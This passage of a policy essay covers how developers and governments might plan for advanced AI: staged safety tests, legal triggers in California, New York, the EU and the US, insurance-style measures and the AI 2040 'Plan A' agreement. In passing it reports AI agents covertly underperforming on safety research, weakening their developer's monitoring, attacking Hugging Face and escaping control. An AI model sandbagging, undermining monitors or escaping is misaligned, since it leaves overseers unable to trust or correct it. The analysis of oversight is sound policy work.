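|---|---|---|
| Agents complete tasks that people define | Agents work equally hard on safety and capabilities; monitors catch planted violations | The company's head of safety |
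| Agents run experiments for weeks between reviews | Outside assessors repeat the tests on unreleased models | The head of safety or the outside assessors |
| Agents choose research questions | Experts who don't know the source rate the agents' choices as highly as people's | A body that the founders cannot overrule |
| Agents design and train their successor | Outside experts accept a safety case; staff can restore the old system without the agents' help | That body or a public authority |

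The test has to be specific enough that the model could fail it. A developer would need about 500 graded items under each description of the work to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Astra's at the usual 5% significance level, and about 5,000 to detect a gap of two percentage points. These numbers hold only if the items are independent and the model does not recognise the test, so the developer should also compare the agents' effort on real projects.

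The plan also needs a default for unclear results. Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold for a long time without clearly passing it, and METR's estimates for the pace of research ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer that may go ahead whenever the evidence is ambiguous will nearly always be able to do so. Requiring it to stay at the current step until the evidence is good enough gives its staff a strong reason to develop better tests.

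The same body needs both the power to stop the work and access to the evidence. METR saw much more of Anthropic's data than the public did, but it could not compel the company to answer a request or slow down. A board that can halt a project but sees only its managers' summaries will rarely have grounds to halt it.

Finally, the plan should cover what happens after success. If OpenAI has an automated researcher in March 2028, it will have a faster way to build its next model and a strong commercial reason to start immediately. It could promise now that for the first six months its agents will work only on alignment, monitoring and security, and that the next large training run will wait for an outside review. Keeping that promise means giving up more progress as research speeds up. At twice the old pace, a six-month delay gives up what used to be a year of progress. A developer should therefore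 make the promise before it has the system, and let an outside party decide whether to lift the restrictions early.

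## Writing a government's plan

A developer can drop a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A government can turn such commitments into legal duties, but companies and officials then need to know when the duties begin. The arrival of AGI is usually a bad trigger, even though it is easy to write into a law.

### Whether a law should name AGI

Naming AGI can get officials to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. The US Congress did this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the Secretary of Defense had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Lawfare lists its tasks as forecasting AI development, assessing what adversaries are likely to build, analysing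 threats, writing policies to reduce the risks, and planning for advanced systems such as AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count the section among the most notable AI provisions in the act.

Senator Mike Rounds originally proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that by December negotiators from both chambers had settled on the broader name and kept AGI in the remit. The change makes sense, because a committee on "AI futures" can start work without first agreeing on what AGI is. Its progress is hard to judge because it appears to have made nothing public so far. The January report may be the first evidence of what it has done.

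A ban needs a much more exact definition than a planning committee does. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Its officials would have to decide whether a planned model would be superintelligent before anyone trained it, since a ban that applied only to finished systems would come too late.

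Six days later, President Trump gave the same word a different meaning. In Executive Order 14434, he told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, such as a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, the official term can't be used to identify which systems are dangerous.

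### What the existing triggers catch

Laws already in force or about to take effect use neither term. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

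New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

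The EU's AI Act relies on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that a very capable general-purpose model could cause across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored at 27% on the way to AGI, would exceed the European threshold but not California's.

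| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and revenue (California) | The largest developers, including some internal use of models | Capable models that need less computing; the heaviest duties skip developers with few sales |
| Revenue (New York, Illinois) | Established companies | A well-funded start-up that has not sold much yet |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Nearly all leading models | Most of what happens before a model reaches the market |
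| Secret test of hacking ability (US, 2026) | Models that are good at cyberattacks | Biological weapons, automated AI research, deception |

Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But a threshold based on it goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and could fall below California's threshold with the same abilities. If a legislature keeps lowering the threshold to compensate, the law will cover a growing number of ordinary models.

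A trigger can also cover the right company but miss the important event. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But a developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It might have had to report the agents that weakened its monitoring, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

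Constantin notes that the European Commission can carry out its own evaluation of a model only once the model is on the market. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the AI Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction, though it does require that people can safely switch off certain systems. That requirement is one of the rules for high-risk uses, which an amendment has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

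None of these triggers depends on how much AI research AI systems do, so Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research created no new duties under them.

### The US arrangement of 2026

The federal government tried a trigger based on ability in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

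*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, identifies several weaknesses. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Officials would also collect sensitive details about the most powerful models in one place, which would attract spies. The briefing describes a shift in focus from safety, such as whether a system shares human values, to security against attacks. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order requires AI used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable", but that standard covers only systems the government adopts for its own use.

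The voluntary approach lasted ten days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, against the company. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from the market. Both models returned on 1 July.

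OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. The company accepted the vetting but did not want it to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

On 4 August the leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework, which the administration did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. They could not tell what would be expected of them. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

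GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, went through the new process before its release in September. According to Constantin, Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had asked for no changes. OpenAI blocked the most advanced hacking abilities in the version for approved business users and in the one it planned for paying subscribers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found these safeguards adequate or missed something, because the test is classified and the findings are private.

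Even a perfect test of hacking ability would have missed Astra's covert underperformance on safety research.

The administration added further to the arrangement at the end of September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

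The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". This is the first time in this sequence that officials have asked about control of the models themselves rather than about hackers who might use them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

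Critics with quite different politics call the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this when Trump signed the June order. Just Security argues that the administration would need to use an existing law or get a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. The action against Anthropic suggests a way around this, because a company that has seen the government use export controls once has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" review.

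The main fault is that nobody outside the government knows the rule. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suspects that the administration acted because of its long feud with Anthropic, not because the model alarmed it. That suspicion may be unfair, but a published standard and a right of appeal would let people check. There is a case for keeping test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass, but it doesn't justify hiding which abilities count, what happens when a model fails, or who decides.

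Three bills before Congress would write the system into law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before release. A statute would be harder to discard than an executive order. Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

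### Planning without knowing whether control is possible

Officials have to choose a policy while experts still disagree about control. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a survey in which dozens of current and former officials thought there was at least a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, so the result is a poor guide to what officials in general believe. But it shows that some of the people who would write a government's plan take the possibility seriously.

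Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal obligation to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law and holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They consider it a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life. They admit that lawyers still debate its exact content, and no government has to accept their reading. The principle also doesn't specify which measures a government should choose.

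It helps to start with measures that are useful whether or not control turns out to be possible.

| Measure | If people can control advanced AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Criminals can't copy a useful system and remove its safeguards | Fewer groups can run an uncontrollable one |
| Require reports of incidents | Developers learn from each other's mistakes | Officials get an earlier warning |
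| Hire staff who can test models | Good systems reach the public sooner | The government can recognise a reason to stop |
| Keep a register of large computing clusters | Regulators know whom to inspect | Inspectors can check that a halt is real |
| Pay companies to reach AGI faster | People get the benefits sooner | The catastrophe comes sooner |

The last measure is a bet that AGI can be controlled. The others are more like insurance, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose it costs a government 1 unit to build the ability to stop development. If control proves impossible, the loss would be 1,000 units, and the ability to stop would have a one-in-five chance of preventing it. Building that ability is then worthwhile if the chance that control is impossible is more than 0.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the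 same measure, although they would disagree about whether to stop today.

A government should also decide in advance what would make it slow or stop development. Once a company has a valuable model ready, its investors and customers will push for release, and officials will be tempted to interpret unclear evidence generously. For example, a rule could bar a developer from starting its next large training run if AI does 90% of the developer's research and outside experts have not accepted a safety case. The rule also needs a way to end the halt, such as a statement of the specific evidence required. Otherwise people will oppose every pause because they expect it to be permanent.

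The first response should usually be mild because tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. About two-thirds of the models it flags will be safe. A 30-day inspection of each flagged model is a reasonable burden for finding most of the dangerous ones, but an automatic ban would be much harder to defend.

The plan works only if officials can check what developers are doing. They need access to models that companies use only internally, since an automated researcher may never go on sale. They also need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what kind of work runs on them. Hiring and training the staff takes years, so a government can't wait until models reach a capability threshold before it starts. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten years and an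 inspectorate takes three years to build, a government that starts now has a 30% chance of being ready too late. Starting in two years raises that chance to 50%.

The same uncertainty is a reason to prepare for several thresholds. AI that helps to make biological weapons, AI that automates research and AI that could maintain its own supply chain might appear years apart and in any order. Under a plan that depends on "AGI by 2030", officials might relax if 2030 passed without AGI, or be unprepared if one of these abilities appeared in 2027.

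### Costs and objections

Early rules may focus on the wrong risk. The June order shows how easily this happens. Officials were alarmed by what new models could do to computer networks, so they designed a test for hacking, and the harder question of control came up only in October. A legislature can reduce the problem by letting a regulator update the list of dangerous abilities, but that gives the regulator more power. The James Madison Institute warns that if companies need the government's permission to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return, at first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. A government that wants the power to block models should limit the reasons for doing so and let courts review each decision.

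Reviews also delay useful products. A 30-day review probably does only modest harm, because a company can work on its next model in the meantime. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. Uncertainty about the rules may do more harm than the review itself. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an industry that has to guess the rules from one intervention to the next.

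The most serious objection is that restraint could give another country the lead. RANE warns that the administration's limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. The strength of this objection depends on the measure. Incident reports barely slow a leading developer, and better protection against theft helps it stay ahead. A long halt could well end a country's lead, and the race models discussed earlier suggest that one country stopping alone may achieve little. So a government can adopt most of the insurance measures alone, but a long halt makes much more sense as part of an agreement that it can verify.

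### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes such an agreement in detail. Its six authors, who include the forecaster Eli Lifland, earlier wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race between companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. "Plan A" is their recommendation for avoiding both. They present it as a story in which governments follow the plan, imperfectly and only just in time. They don't expect governments to follow it, but they intend the story's consequences as predictions of what would happen if governments did.

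The plan has these main steps:

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence.
2. Companies make all their AI research public, so that every country can see what is happening and help to enforce limits.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
4. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which appears to mean that each could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapsed.
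5. Companies in several countries develop more capable systems slowly and together, and reach superintelligence in 2040.

The proposal depends on several assumptions about what would happen without it. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. It expects the leading company to have only a small lead and not to slow down on its own, and it thinks people would lose control of the AI if the race continued. If a company did manage to align its systems, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months and could use it to take over. This is why the plan spreads the technology among many companies instead of choosing the most careful one.

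The timing is a weak point even if these assumptions are right. If superintelligence could arrive in a year, an agreement in 2029 might be too late. The paper calls for governments to act sooner, but uses 2029 because a story needs dates.

Under the plan, publishing all research would let outsiders check for danger and prevent one company from gaining a secret lead, but it would also teach everyone how to build powerful systems. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given system would fall about 177,000-fold between 2029 and 2040. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the computing power needed would fall about 2,000-fold. The agreement would presumably slow this progress, but inspectors who could find every large data centre in 2029 might need to find very small ones by 2040. The AI Futures Project devotes separate supplements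 to covert projects and to verification.

The agreement would also have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and any change of leadership in China. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57% chance of lasting 11 years. If it collapsed late, dozens of companies would be close to superintelligence instead of a few.

Finally, superintelligence may still be uncontrollable in 2040. In the earlier illustration, where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, 11 years of safety work would reduce it to about 6%. If the risk fell by only a fiftieth each year, it would still be about 16% after 11 years. The parties would do better to tie the last step to a safety case than to a year.

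Plan A has an advantage over most proposals. The AI Futures Project argues that many AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. It wrote such a story for Plan A, which makes the plan's weak points much easier to find. A government could do the same with its own policies before adopting them.

### What countries have agreed so far

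Current international commitments are far weaker than Plan A. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

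Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

| | Who has agreed | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Nobody | Publish AI research, accept verification and slow down | 2029 for the agreement, in the story |
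| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate"; share alerts | None |
| UN proposal | Nobody yet | Negotiate a framework | November 2027 |

A signatory of the Paris Call could comply with it and still release any model, because the text sets no common limit on risk and signatories can dispute when testing is appropriate. The alerts are more promising because companies could start sharing them immediately and would all benefit from knowing how another company's agents escaped.

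Guterres's proposal has a deadline and includes independent oversight, but it binds no country until governments negotiate and accept a text. American support looks unlikely. Wiley reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, by contrast, is a binding treaty. Druzin and colleagues call it the first of its kind but note that it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specifically address the risk that AI could end humanity. Governments that want to go further could start with the Paris Call's alerts by agreeing which incidents companies must report and within how many hours. They would not need to define AGI to do this, and other countries could join later.
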